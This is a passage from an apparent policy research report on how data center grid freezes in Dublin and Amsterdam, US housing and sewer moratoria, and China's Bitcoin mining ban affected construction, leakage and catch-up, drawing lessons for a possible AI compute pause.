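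The policy mattered most in Dublin, where the grid had little spare capacity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) lists Dublin and Amsterdam as hubs that had to pause new projects for lack of grid capacity. It notes that expanding the grid takes much longer than building a data center. A freeze that lasts until the grid catches up can therefore hold back several generations of projects.

The policy limited new connection offers and left existing contracts in place. Data center electricity use rose by about 31 percent in 2022, the first full year of the restrictions. Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* quotes the statistics office, which attributed the rise to existing data centers using more electricity and new ones still joining the grid.

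An existing data center can grow a good deal without a new connection because operators contract for more power than they need at first. Amsterdam's data centers had 150 MW under contract in 2024, but their recorded peaks added up to only about 100 MW. They could have increased their peak use by about half before reaching their contracted limits.

Some Irish developers tried to bypass the electricity grid by connecting to the gas network and generating power on site, as developers in Texas do. This avoids the shortage of cables and substations but adds demand for the gas that power stations also use. The CRU's 2025 draft policy acknowledged how closely the gas and electricity networks interact, according to Ruane's *CRU proposed decision paper on Large Energy Users*. National statistics on metered electricity probably exclude the power that data centers generate for themselves, and so may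 understate how much the industry grew under the freeze.

### Growth before, during and after the freezes

Ireland has better data than the Netherlands. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes data center electricity use for every year since 2015. For the Netherlands, the longest comparable series is the trade body's count of floor space, which the city of Amsterdam reprints. About 71 percent of that space is in the Amsterdam region. Percentages in the table show growth over the previous year.

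| Year | Dutch floor area with offices, thousand m² | Dutch data floor, thousand m² | Irish data center electricity, GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 506 | 267 | 2,182 (+24%) |
| 2019 | 571 (+13%) | 328 (+23%) | 2,490 (+14%) |
| 2020 | 650 (+14%) | 353 (+8%) | 3,030 (+22%) |
| 2021 | 713 (+10%) | 369 (+5%) | 4,012 (+32%) |
| 2022 | 762 (+7%) | 377 (+2%) | 5,273 (+31%) |
| 2023 | 792 (+4%) | 386 (+2%) | 6,339 (+20%) |
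| 2024 | n/a | n/a | 6,973 (+10%) |
| 2025 | n/a | n/a | 7,663 (+10%) |

Irish data centers used 91 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2021. Their average draw rose from about 460 MW to about 875 MW, and their share of national consumption rose from 14 to 23 percent. All other consumption grew by 3 percent over the same period. Data centers' annual increase peaked at 1,261 GWh in 2022, fell to 634 GWh in 2024, and rose slightly to 690 GWh in 2025.

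One would expect that pattern when developers gradually use up old contracts and cannot get new ones. If consumption had kept rising by 1,261 GWh a year, it would have reached about 9,060 GWh in 2025, 18 percent above the actual figure. The freeze may explain part of that gap, but growth could also have slowed for other reasons. The CSO's figures cover the whole country, so they can't show how much of the growth was in Dublin. The office also has to identify data centers partly by searching for operators' names.

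Dutch floor space kept growing too, but more slowly each year from 2021. The number of data centers was 189 in both 2019 and 2023, so the added space was in larger buildings. The one-year halt of 2019 can't account for the whole slowdown, because the region's later caps, the national ban and the full grid all came after it. Floor space also doesn't measure upgrades to the machines inside. Better Dutch figures may be hard to get. In *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Klos*, Van Veldhoven-van der Meer (2026) answered parliamentary questions about a newspaper report that Google and Microsoft were withholding the energy use of their largest data centers from the government.

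The Dutch restrictions seem to have taken effect sooner than Ireland's. Amsterdam added 62 MW in 2023, the least of Europe's five main hubs, according to figures from the property consultancy CBRE, reported by DCD. London was second lowest with 82 MW, so Dublin must have added at least that much, two years after the CRU's direction. Amsterdam added no capacity in the first quarter of 2024.

### Where the blocked projects went

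Some of the building moved to parts of the Netherlands that the national rule exempts. Microsoft announced another phase of its campus at Middenmeer, in Hollands Kroon, in September 2025. By February 2026 it was planting trees around the expansion site, Microsoft (2026) reported. Google broke ground on a €600 million data center in Groningen in April 2024, DCD reported. Both areas already had hyperscale data centers, so some of the expansion would probably have happened without any restrictions.

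Developers have also used sites outside the exempt areas. *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s* (Grinwis, 2026), a motion in the lower house, described the planned data centers in Amsterdam and Lelystad as hyperscale in practice but not in law.

The claim that demand left the country comes mainly from the industry. The Dutch Data Center Association wrote in 2024 that the 2019 halt had caused international demand, especially for large blocks of space, to drop sharply and move elsewhere in Europe. Andrew Jay of CBRE told DCD that the largest cloud companies were looking elsewhere. Both are well placed to hear about lost deals, although the association represents companies that the halt hurt. Neither gave DCD a figure for how much capacity had moved.

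The IEA mentions the growing importance of Copenhagen and Milan near its account of the pauses in Dublin and Amsterdam, but it doesn't say the pauses caused that growth. This is weak evidence of a shift to the Nordic countries and no evidence of a shift to Spain. We can't estimate a leakage rate like the one for Johor, because developers who turned away from Amsterdam or Dublin could choose among many countries, all of which were growing for their own reasons.

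The Amsterdam halt also seems to have driven projects away from places it did not cover. Edgar van Essen, who runs the Amsterdam operator Switch Datacenters, told DCD that American companies saw headlines about a closed city and moved on, although most of the region was still open. He said the two municipalities made up less than 20 percent of the region. He may have meant land area, because Haarlemmermeer's notice describes them as home to the great majority of data centers and new applications.

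### Limits on land and limits on power

A limit on land leaves developers free to use each hectare more intensively, so it restrains computing less as buildings get taller and machines denser. The Microsoft towers, for example, would put 45 MW on each hectare. Power is closer than land to what an AI developer needs, but a limit on power takes effect slowly if it covers only new connections, as the Irish case shows. A compute pause that worked through the grid would have to restrict how much of their contracted power existing customers could use, or accept years of growth under old contracts.

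Neither country went back to its earlier rules. In Ireland, the CRU published a draft policy in February 2025, after a 19-month review (Mondaq's *CRU sets out revised grid connection pathway for data centres*), and the final version on December 12. The final policy replaced the 2021 direction and applies to all new data center applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). The de facto moratorium had lasted four years.

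For data centers above 10 MVA, DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists three main criteria:

- new dispatchable generation, meaning power that can be turned up on request, on site or nearby;
- new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the data center's annual demand;
- the location of the connection, which counts against a site where the grid is constrained.

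New data centers must generate electricity and supply it to the wider market, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). On-site generation, once a way around the freeze, thus became a condition of joining the grid.

Under the renewable requirement, a 100 MW data center running at full load, which uses 876 GWh a year, would need about 700 GWh of new renewable power. By Boekholt-O'Sullivan's figures, that is the annual output of 17 or 18 of the 11 MW turbines in the newest Dutch offshore wind farms. The same data center filled with AI hardware would cost about $4.4 billion at Epoch AI's typical rate, so a large AI company might well pay for the power too. The new terms slow construction and raise its cost, but they don't cap how much companies can build. Their effect can't yet be seen in consumption figures for 2025, because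 any data center proposed after the December decision would still be in planning or under construction.

The Dutch restrictions may tighten. Economic affairs state secretary Aerdts (2026) told parliament in August that the government was considering stricter criteria for the hyperscale ban and would present a national approach to data centers in the autumn. AI gigafactories, the large computing centers that the EU wants to build, fall under the ban if they exceed both thresholds. Beckerman's November motion, *Motie van het lid Beckerman over ook kleinere datacenters* (2026), proposed extending the ban to smaller data centers and to groups of adjacent ones. The government has since postponed its plan until after the Christmas recess, according to a letter to parliament published by 1848.nl, *Verzoek tot omwisseling Commissiedebatten Digitale infrastructuur & economie en Digitale Grondrechten*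 (2026).

Meanwhile the same government is trying to relieve the power shortage, and in September it decided on crisis legislation to expand the grid faster. Monterie (2026), in *Kabinet grijpt in met crisiswetgeving om vol stroomnet sneller uit te breiden*, expected this to bring new data centers much closer to being built. The broadcaster NOS reported that data centers accounted for a third of all the power that customers had requested, enough for 15 million households, and Aerdts (2026) answered questions about the report in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Dassen over het NOS-bericht*. If the grid expands before the government tightens its criteria, developers could build many data centers of nearly 10 hectares each without breaking the national rule.

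## Statistical studies: housing, sewer and water moratoria

The slowdowns in Amsterdam and Ireland had several causes, and no one can observe what would have happened without the freezes. Moratoria on house building have a longer and better measured record. American towns and counties have imposed them since the 1970s, usually because they were short of sewer capacity, water or roads, and researchers have compared places that had a moratorium with places that did not.

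### The sewer moratoria around Washington, DC

In May 1970 Maryland's health secretary restricted new sewer connections in five drainage basins in Montgomery and Prince George's counties, the Maryland suburbs of Washington. The local sewer agency, the Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission, was discharging raw sewage into rivers because its facilities could not handle the flow. The commission extended the moratoria to the rest of Montgomery County in May 1972 and to more of Prince George's County in June. Home builders sued, arguing that the government had taken their property without compensation, a claim the Tahoe landowners would also make later. The United States District Court in Maryland drew its account of this history in *Smoke Rise, Inc. v. Washington Suburban San. Com'n* (1975) from the builders' complaint.

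Ending the moratoria required more treatment capacity. A 1970 agreement called for enlarging the regional plant at Blue Plains from 240 to 309 million gallons a day and building another plant, both by 1977. But Montgomery County's council couldn't settle on a site for the new plant. In January 1973 it chose Dickerson, switched to Darnestown a week later, and postponed the decision a week after that. It chose Darnestown again in March, the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the site's outfall in August, and the governor picked Dickerson in October.

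Meanwhile the exemptions got narrower. In August 1973 the state allowed connections in two of the basins for any building that already had a permit. On September 19 the commission limited the exemption to buildings under construction by September 13. Because the cutoff had already passed, developers could not qualify by hurrying to break ground.

The moratoria were still in force in August 1975, more than five years after the first orders. By then a state law had made part of the restriction permanent, so lifting the emergency orders would not have let building resume as freely as before. From July 1974, the law barred counties from approving subdivisions or building permits unless sewerage would be adequate, as the same court explained in *Wincamp Partnership v. Anne Arundel County, Md* (1978).

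A recent Maryland moratorium ended much sooner. On February 26, 2026, Anne Arundel County halted development around Baltimore's airport because peak flows had exceeded the sewers' capacity. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Sewer Limits Force Development Moratorium In Baltimore Suburbs* warned that the stoppage could last for years. The county lifted the moratorium on June 3 by borrowing capacity that the airport wasn't using, according to CBS News' *Anne Arundel County lifts sewer-related development moratorium*. In Anne Arundel County's *County Executive Pittman Lifts Sewer Capacity Moratorium* (2026), officials also credited the use of actual peak-flow data. A grid operator might similarly end a freeze on data centers where customers have reserved more power than they draw, as in Amsterdam.

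### Water moratoria in Goleta and Bolinas

Goleta, a fast-growing area on the California coast near Santa Barbara, ran short of water in the early 1970s. In 1972 its water district halted new connections, which stopped new construction, according to the Goleta Water District's published history. By 1983 the district had eased the moratorium to allow some building with water that customers had saved or that farmland no longer needed. The Santa Barbara Independent's *‘Stealth’ Water Demand Fuels Goleta Growth During Drought* dates the whole moratorium from 1972 to 1996. A new 143-mile pipeline from the state's water system reached the area in July 1997, according to the Goleta Water District's *Cachuma Project*.

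As in Maryland, a limit stayed in place after the halt ended. An ordinance that voters approved in 1991 lets the district release at most 1 percent of its supply each year for new connections. During a later drought, the district stopped releasing any, but it still had to honor old permits, meters and service agreements, some dating from the 1950s. The local news site Edhat reported that the district approved connections for hundreds of new homes on that basis. These old water rights allowed construction to continue, much as old grid contracts did in Ireland.

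Bolinas, a small coastal town north of San Francisco, used a moratorium for a different purpose, to halt population growth. The writer Fred Bernstein traces the moratorium to an oil spill in January 1971 that brought thousands of people to the town. Residents who opposed plans for a highway and harbor realized they could control growth through water and sewer permits, and that year they won control of the board of the Bolinas Community Public Utility District, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Debate Is 'Remote' in Bolinas*. The new board stopped new water connections for this purpose on November 26, 1971, according to *Radical environmental protectionism in a small community*, a study of the moratorium. The utility at first exempted buildings if they were under construction or a permit application had been filed by that date, but it later removed these exemptions in *Resolution No. 207*.

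The utility's website still listed a page on the moratorium in 2026, which suggests it has lasted 55 years. The right to connect has become valuable. Bernstein reports that the sellers of a single water meter hoped to raise more than $500,000 at auction.

More water could solve Goleta's problem, but the Bolinas board wanted connections to be unavailable. A compute pause that relied on a power shortage would probably end as Goleta's moratorium did, once someone built more supply, whether or not AI had become safer. A pause meant to slow AI would need a separate condition for lifting it.

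### Why the effect of a moratorium is hard to measure

Places tend to adopt moratoria because they are growing fast. If a researcher compares these places with slow-growing neighbors, the moratoria may seem to have no effect, or even to increase building. Comparing a place with its own past may instead overstate the effect, because a county that acts at the height of a boom would probably have seen construction fall anyway.

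Starting in the 1980s, for example, Montgomery County stopped approving new subdivisions in areas where development had reached ceilings based on road capacity. Kensington/Wheaton never had one of these moratoria, yet the number of homes completed there fell from 300 a year in the late 1980s to about 50 a year in the late 1990s, according to *Impact of the Annual Growth Policy on the Pace of New Development* (Moritz, 2003). If the county had imposed a moratorium there in 1990, people might have blamed it for the whole decline.

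Leakage can also distort a comparison between towns. Suppose two similar towns would each have built 100 homes, but a moratorium in one moves 40 of them to the other. The first town then builds 60 homes and the second 140, a difference of 80, although the total is still 200.

Bento, Towe and Geoghegan (2007), in *The effects of moratoria on residential development*, dealt with the first problem by matching. They studied Howard County, Maryland, where an ordinance limits development if public facilities are inadequate. They estimated how likely each place was to be restricted, given its characteristics, and compared restricted places with unrestricted ones that had a similar likelihood. They found that the ordinance slowed development by the equivalent of about 355 homes over the two years after its enactment. Matching is better than a simple comparison, but it can only account for characteristics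 in the data. If some of the 355 homes were built in the comparison places instead, the county as a whole lost fewer.

### Rushing to act before a restriction

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) is the most careful study of people trying to get ahead of a restriction. The Act prohibits landowners from damaging the habitat of red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines. Protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber at mid-1990s prices, but owners whose land had no woodpeckers could cut freely. The study used data on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina, surveyed in 1984 and 1990, to test whether owners cut sooner when the birds lived nearby.

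Landowners were more likely to cut their trees when there were more woodpecker colonies nearby. For 50-year-old trees, the predicted probability of harvest was 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171 colonies, the average in the area where the birds were most common. Lueck and Michael suspect that a small number of owners cut much earlier, while most changed nothing.

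This design avoids much of the usual difficulty because the risk of restriction depended on where the birds lived, not on a government's reaction to a logging boom. Lueck and Michael also accounted for the trees' age, species and value. The effect was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles, possibly because some owners that close were already under restrictions and could not cut. Their follow-up (Lueck and Michael 2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s, when officials relaxed the rules. A 1992 draft manual halved the acreage that owners had to protect, and from 1995 owners who protected a base population could avoid further restrictions. If the relaxed rules explain the decline in early cutting, milder restrictions cause smaller rushes.

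Some landowners reacted much more strongly when they could see a restriction coming. In 1999 North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and within a few months landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much as in a normal year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. The economists John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood found that, near Tucson, Arizona, owners developed land designated as habitat for an endangered owl about a year earlier than comparable land. Adler, a law professor, summarizes their work in *Anti-Conservation Incentives* and notes that the government had published the proposed habitat months before it imposed any restrictions. He is a strong critic of the Endangered Species Act, but the Tucson result agrees with the woodpecker study.

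This evidence about building permits is indirect, but the incentive is similar. Cutting pines early costs a commercial owner little, since the best age to cut them varies only between about 30 and 35 years. Applying early for a data center permit is also cheap, so a long public debate about a moratorium will probably bring in applications. But a developer can't get chips and transformers installed in a few weeks. Early applications therefore add compute only if a permit or application is enough to protect a project from the moratorium, and the Washington commission's rule of September 1973 would have stopped most projects that had only paperwork.

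### Building and prices in neighboring towns

The clearest estimate of leakage in housing comes from the Baltimore area. *Not my problem* (2017) estimates that housing supply in adjacent counties rose by 42 to 97 percent after Baltimore County made an extensive change to its zoning. The study compares places in the surrounding counties that were next to Baltimore County with places that were not. This largely avoids bias from Baltimore County's reasons for rezoning, because the places compared had not changed their own rules. The researchers also looked for a similar effect in places and periods where there should have been none, and did not find one.

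These percentages measure the increase in building in the adjacent places, not the leakage rate, which is the share of construction prevented in Baltimore County that moved there. If the adjacent places would otherwise have built 1,000 homes, they built 420 to 970 more. That would be 42 to 97 percent of the lost construction if the policy had prevented 1,000 homes in Baltimore County, but only about 11 to 24 percent if it had prevented 4,000. The policy was also a zoning change rather than a temporary halt. Developers have less reason to move if they expect to be able to build on their original site in a year.

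Growth controls can shift homebuilding a considerable distance. In *Spillovers and Local Growth Controls*, Byun, Waldorf and Esparza (2005) linked some of the unusually high construction in certain parts of California to growth controls elsewhere in the state. The controls that displaced building were almost all in coastal cities, and the new homes went mainly to the edges of metropolitan areas and to the interior.

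Prices help show how complete such a shift is. If buyers saw all suburbs as interchangeable, one suburb's moratorium could not make its houses more expensive than similar houses next door. Katz and Rosen (1987), in *The Interjurisdictional Effects of Growth Controls on Housing Prices*, studied 1,673 house sales in 63 San Francisco suburbs from January to June 1979. They compared 175 houses in towns that had capped building permits, or stopped issuing them across most of the town, for at least a year since 1973 with houses in towns that had not. After adjusting for size, age, commuting time, property taxes and other features, they found prices about 19 to 46 percent higher in the restricted towns. The paper gives the range as 17 to 38 percent because it reports differences in logarithms.

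This result is less secure than the Baltimore one. Attractive towns may be more likely to adopt growth controls, and sales from a single half-year can't show whether their houses already cost more before the controls. Katz and Rosen recognized this problem and found that adding more measures of quality, where they had them, made no real difference. Navarro, Carson and Engle object that growth controls can make a town more pleasant, which may explain most or all of the price gap. But if scarcity explains part of the gap, some households were willing to pay a lot more rather than move to the next suburb.

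Builders can also change what they build. Harford County, Maryland, stopped preliminary approvals of housing in overcrowded school districts, then paused seniors' housing for 90 days because the county suspected builders were using it to get around the law (Builder's *Maryland's Senior Moment* reported the vote). Data center developers might try to use New York's exemptions for research and manufacturing in the same way.

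The direction of these findings carries over to data centers, but the distances and prices probably don't. Households need to live near work, and many want to stay near family or a particular school. AI training doesn't have to be near its users, so a company has less reason to pay a large premium to stay in a restricted county. Leakage is therefore likely to be higher for AI training than for housing if developers can find power elsewhere.

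Less development would move to nearby places if they had similar restrictions. Christafore and Leguizamon (2012) note in *Spatial Spillovers of Land Use Regulation in the United States* that research since 1998 has found a relationship between neighboring cities' levels of land use regulation. Local restrictions on data centers are now so common that a developer leaving one county may well find that the next one has them too.

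### Construction after a moratorium ends

Moritz, who was research manager at Montgomery County's planning department, tried to estimate how much more the county would have built without its subdivision moratoria. For each application that had waited more than a year, staff assumed the county would otherwise have approved it sooner, and moved its estimated completion date earlier to match. The table gives the results for housing by five-year period.

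| Period | Homes completed | Estimate without moratoria | Total shortfall at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–89 | 44,443 | 45,920 | 1,477 |
| 1990–94 | 17,413 | 23,064 | 7,128 |
| 1995–99 | 18,570 | 17,347 | 5,905 |

Between 1995 and 1999, builders completed about 1,200 more homes than they would have without the earlier moratoria, making up only 17 percent of the shortfall that had accumulated by 1994. Commercial building seems to have recovered more. Its shortfall, measured in jobs the buildings could hold, fell to about 5,400 by 1999. The memo gives inconsistent figures for the peak shortfall, from about 15,400 to 36,300 jobs, so the recovery was somewhere between 65 and 85 percent.

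Even that range may overstate the catching up, because the method almost guarantees some. It counts a delayed project as missing only until the project is finished, and it leaves out projects that developers never proposed. Moritz acknowledged that developers had learned to hold back applications until a moratorium was over or about to end, and thought the method understated the total effect. A second estimate used a statistical model based on each area's moratoria, previously approved projects and economic conditions. It put the 1999 shortfall at 5,200 homes, close to the first estimate, and 27,000 jobs, five times the first estimate. Its margin of error was wide.

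The effects also varied by area. In North Bethesda, completions fell from 300 homes a year to about 100 after a moratorium began in 1989, and returned to their old level two years after the county lifted it in 1993. In Cloverly, completions fell from 250 a year to fewer than 50 and stayed at around 50 after the moratorium ended. In Fairland/White Oak, developers kept putting up commercial buildings through years of moratorium because they had approvals from the early 1980s.

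Projects that already had approval could still go ahead during a 2019 moratorium that covered about 12 percent of Montgomery County. Developers there had permission for 10,716 homes, although Bisnow's *Montgomery County To Halt Housing Development In Parts Of Bethesda, Silver Spring* warned that the moratorium might make them harder to finance. Data centers would also see a delay between a halt in approvals and a fall in construction, but it should be shorter, because approved subdivisions in Montgomery County took three to five years on average to complete, while a data center takes about one to 3.6 years from ground-breaking to operation.

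The rate of catching up is a much poorer guide. Moritz thought the economy was by far the main reason the gap narrowed. A recession in 1991 reduced demand until new development fitted within the county's limits. The county also raised those limits and, for a time, let developers pay a fee to build in restricted areas. Demand for AI compute has been growing rapidly, so many more developers would be ready to build if a moratorium were lifted today. They might still be slow to catch up if they all needed the same electricians and transformers.

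Montgomery County abolished its residential moratoria in November 2020 because they were worsening a housing shortage, according to the law firm Shulman Rogers. Residents who can't find a home, or whose children can't, have reason to press for an end to a housing moratorium. A town that stops a data center may lose tax revenue and construction jobs, but its residents can still use AI services that run on computers elsewhere, so they have less reason to demand that building resume.

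## Location data: how Bitcoin mining moved after bans

The housing studies had to infer leakage from construction and prices in nearby towns. Leakage in Bitcoin mining can be measured more directly, because anyone can calculate how much computing the world devotes to mining. Researchers at the University of Cambridge were already mapping where the machines ran when China, then the largest mining country, banned the industry in 2021. The ban is therefore the best measured case of computing equipment leaving a country.

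### How mining works and why its total is public

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers, called rigs, that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger and earns new bitcoins. The software adjusts the difficulty so that someone succeeds about every ten minutes, however many rigs are running. Anyone can calculate the hashrate, the number of guesses all the rigs together make per second, from the difficulty and the pace of successes, but AI has no such public record. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

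The network pays out about the same number of bitcoins however many rigs are running. If 40 percent of the world's rigs switch off, a miner elsewhere who had 1 percent of the total now has 1.67 percent and earns two thirds more without buying anything. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) concludes that the hashrate should eventually recover from a ban unless the ban permanently lowers bitcoin's price.

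### China's ban and the recovery

China's share of world mining was already falling before the government's crackdown, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The government announced the crackdown in May, citing financial stability and energy conservation. That month China still had 70.9 EH/s, or 44 percent of the total, according to Cambridge figures quoted in *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021), which implies a world total of about 161 EH/s.

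Reported mining in China was zero in July and August. The world total fell by 38 percent in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). That is close to China's share, so most Chinese miners actually switched off. Daily figures vary more, and *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain research, reports a drop from 197 to 68 EH/s in one month.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the low point in Bitcoin's total hashrate to June 27, 2021, at 57 EH/s. The hashrate recovered almost to its level before the ban in about six months, reaching 194 EH/s by December 21. In February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

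| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Before the ban, many Chinese miners already moved with the seasons, spending the dry season in Xinjiang, on mainly coal-fired power, and the rainy season in Sichuan, where hydropower was cheap. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 percent at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61 percent at its peak. After the ban, trucks carried rigs into Kazakhstan, where a busy trade in used machines developed, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023).

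### How the map infers location

Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards. A rig connects to its pool's server from an IP address, a numerical internet address that usually shows which country the rig is in. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few pools add up their hashrate by country and send the centre only the totals. Around the time of the ban, the four participating pools handled about 34 percent of world mining, and the researchers assumed the rest was distributed the same way. Pools that had been based in China dominated the sample, so the estimates may have overstated China's share.

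Miners can disguise their location by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or proxy server in another country. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9 percent of the world's hashrate, about 11 EH/s, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Long detours delay the connection and cost miners some revenue, so miners normally have little reason to take them, but the ban gave Chinese miners a strong reason to hide their location.

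In September 2021 China reappeared on the map with 30.5 EH/s, 22 percent of the global total. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built that many secret sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept running all summer behind foreign proxies, then felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

The map can be checked against the world total, which doesn't depend on IP addresses. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) used the fall in the total to estimate that 51 percent of mining was exposed to the ban, compared with 44 percent on the map. The figures are close enough to suggest the map was roughly right about China before the ban. They are weaker evidence for the map's accuracy in August, when some Chinese rigs could have been running again under foreign addresses.

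### Leakage after three months and after a year

Between May and August 2021, mining outside China rose from about 90 to 121 EH/s on the map, while mining in China fell by 71 EH/s. Dividing the 30 EH/s gain by China's loss gives a leakage rate of 43 percent after three months. This assumes that world mining would otherwise have stayed at its May level, but it had been growing by about 3 EH/s a month since January. The table also shows the leakage rate if that growth had continued and China had kept its 44 percent share.

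| | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 121 EH/s | 188 EH/s |
| China, as reported | 0 | 40 EH/s |
| Outside China | 121 EH/s | 148 EH/s |
| World total if earlier growth had continued | 170 EH/s | 185 EH/s |
| Leakage, assuming no growth without the ban | 43% | 185% |
| Leakage, assuming continued growth | 34% | 106% |

Disguised connections could make the August leakage rates much too high. If 30 EH/s of mining was still running secretly in China that month, mining outside China had hardly grown and leakage was close to zero. The three-month rate is therefore between zero and about 40 percent.

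The January estimate of 106 percent is more reliable, because by then the world total had returned to its earlier trend, which can be measured without IP addresses. The 185 percent must include new rigs that miners would have bought anyway. The Cambridge map data end in January 2022, eight months after the crackdown began, so we have to extrapolate a one-year rate. Since the world total set a new record in February, leakage after a year was probably around 100 percent. The ban reduced world mining for about half a year and had little lasting effect on the total.

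### Hidden mining in China

Mining in China has continued since the ban. The country had about 145 EH/s in late 2025, or 14.1 percent of the world total, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). That is twice what it had in May 2021, although newer rigs make far more guesses per unit of electricity. The research firm CryptoQuant put China's share at 15 to 20 percent.

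Rig sales also suggest that mining has returned to China. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported that Canaan, the second-largest rig manufacturer, made 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. One miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that much of the region's electricity can't be transmitted elsewhere, so people use it for mining. A source at a rig maker also cited local governments that had built too many data centers and were left with surplus power and computing capacity.

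Philpot (2026) reports in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that China had fallen to about 115 EH/s, or 12.2 percent of the world total, by mid-2026, partly because of enforcement in Xinjiang. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners and runs Hashrate Index. The world total had also fallen, to 940 EH/s, about 12 percent below its December 2025 peak. Philpot attributes this mainly to bitcoin's price falling by half, which made older rigs unprofitable. A low price reduces the incentive to mine in every country, unlike a ban in one.

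### Kazakhstan's limits on the miners it received

Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 1.4 percent in September 2019 to 18.1 percent two years later. Its hashrate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Then power outages and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered operators. By January 2022 the hashrate had fallen to 24.8 EH/s.

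Kazakhstan continued to restrict mining. It rationed electricity, required miners to sell coins through a state-backed financial center, and took more action against illegal operators. By mid-2026 the country had about 15 EH/s of hashrate, less than 2 percent of the world total, and was no longer among the top ten mining countries. The government recently changed direction with a decree that adds tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining.

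World mining reached a record in February 2022, while Kazakhstan was tightening its rules. Kazakhstan's limits alone did not reduce the total, because miners could move their rigs to other host countries, including the United States and many smaller ones. The limits might have had more effect if the United States, which had more than a third of world mining, had adopted similar ones.

### New York's moratorium on fossil-fueled mining

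A few local governments in Washington state adopted moratoria on crypto mining in 2018, according to *Moratorium Nation*. New York passed the first statewide moratorium, which took effect on November 22, 2022, and lasted two years. It was much narrower than China's ban. The bill (New York State Assembly, 2021) stopped new air permits for power plants that burn fossil fuels and supply electricity directly to a mine. Mines that bought power from the grid could still open and expand. Existing plants could renew their permits as long as the mine's electricity use didn't rise, and applications filed before the law took effect were exempt.

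These exemptions protected the state's best-known fossil-fueled mine, the 105 MW Greenidge plant on Seneca Lake. The state had refused to renew its air permit earlier in 2022 under a separate climate law, but the plant kept running during the litigation. In November 2025 the state settled and allowed the plant to run for at least five more years with lower emissions (French and Zhang, 2025, *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner*).

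The mining company Digihost began running rigs at another gas plant, in North Tonawanda, in early 2023, a few months into the moratorium. The plant had previously operated at 4 percent of capacity or less and now ran around the clock, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024). Earthjustice campaigns against these mines, but its account fits the law's text, which restricted new permits but let plants keep using existing ones.

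The law gave the state's environmental department one year to study the industry. The moratorium expired in November 2024 with no study, and a draft came out in May 2025, 30 months after the law took effect. The department could identify only 11 mining operations from public information, because miners don't have to report their electricity use. It estimated that these operations emitted 3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, assuming they all mined at full capacity, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025). The draft's policy options ranged from disclosure rules to prohibition. Reinvent Albany (2025) reported that the study was still a draft in October 2025 and that environmental groups complained it ignored mining's effect on household electricity bills.

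A bill published by the New York State Assembly (2025) would have revived the moratorium until one year after the study was complete. Governor Hochul's 2026 data center order would end under a similar condition. If its study also took 30 months to reach a draft, the order would still be in force in January 2029.

The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, argued in *S.6486-D (Parker) / A.7389-C (Kelles)* that the mining moratorium would not reduce total emissions and might raise them. China's ban gives this argument some support. The Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse, and miners who left Sichuan gave up hydropower. A compute pause in one country could similarly backfire if it sent AI developers to places with weaker safety rules.

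Greenidge has since renamed itself Vulcan and wants another 200 MW from the grid so it can become a data center, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026). The environmental department wouldn't say whether the 2026 order covers the project.

### How far AI computing resembles mining

AI chips are as portable as mining rigs, and people have smuggled them. Both industries also look for cheap power. But a mining rig works well in a shipping container beside a power plant, with fans, a modest internet connection and few staff. Rigs also work independently, so a thousand spread across a hundred sheds do as much as a thousand in one hall. A large AI training run needs many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, usually in a building designed for liquid cooling. If the owners of the 1.1 GW campus at New Carlisle had to leave, they could ship the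 chips, but they would need another gigawatt of power and suitable halls elsewhere. Halls take a long time to build, so AI computing would probably recover from a ban more slowly than mining did, unless other countries had space ready.

A gigawatt AI campus would also be harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine. Chinese miners survived the ban partly by working at small, scattered sites, some of them off the grid. A gigawatt campus is visible in satellite images, though a company could run trained AI models on small clusters in many places.

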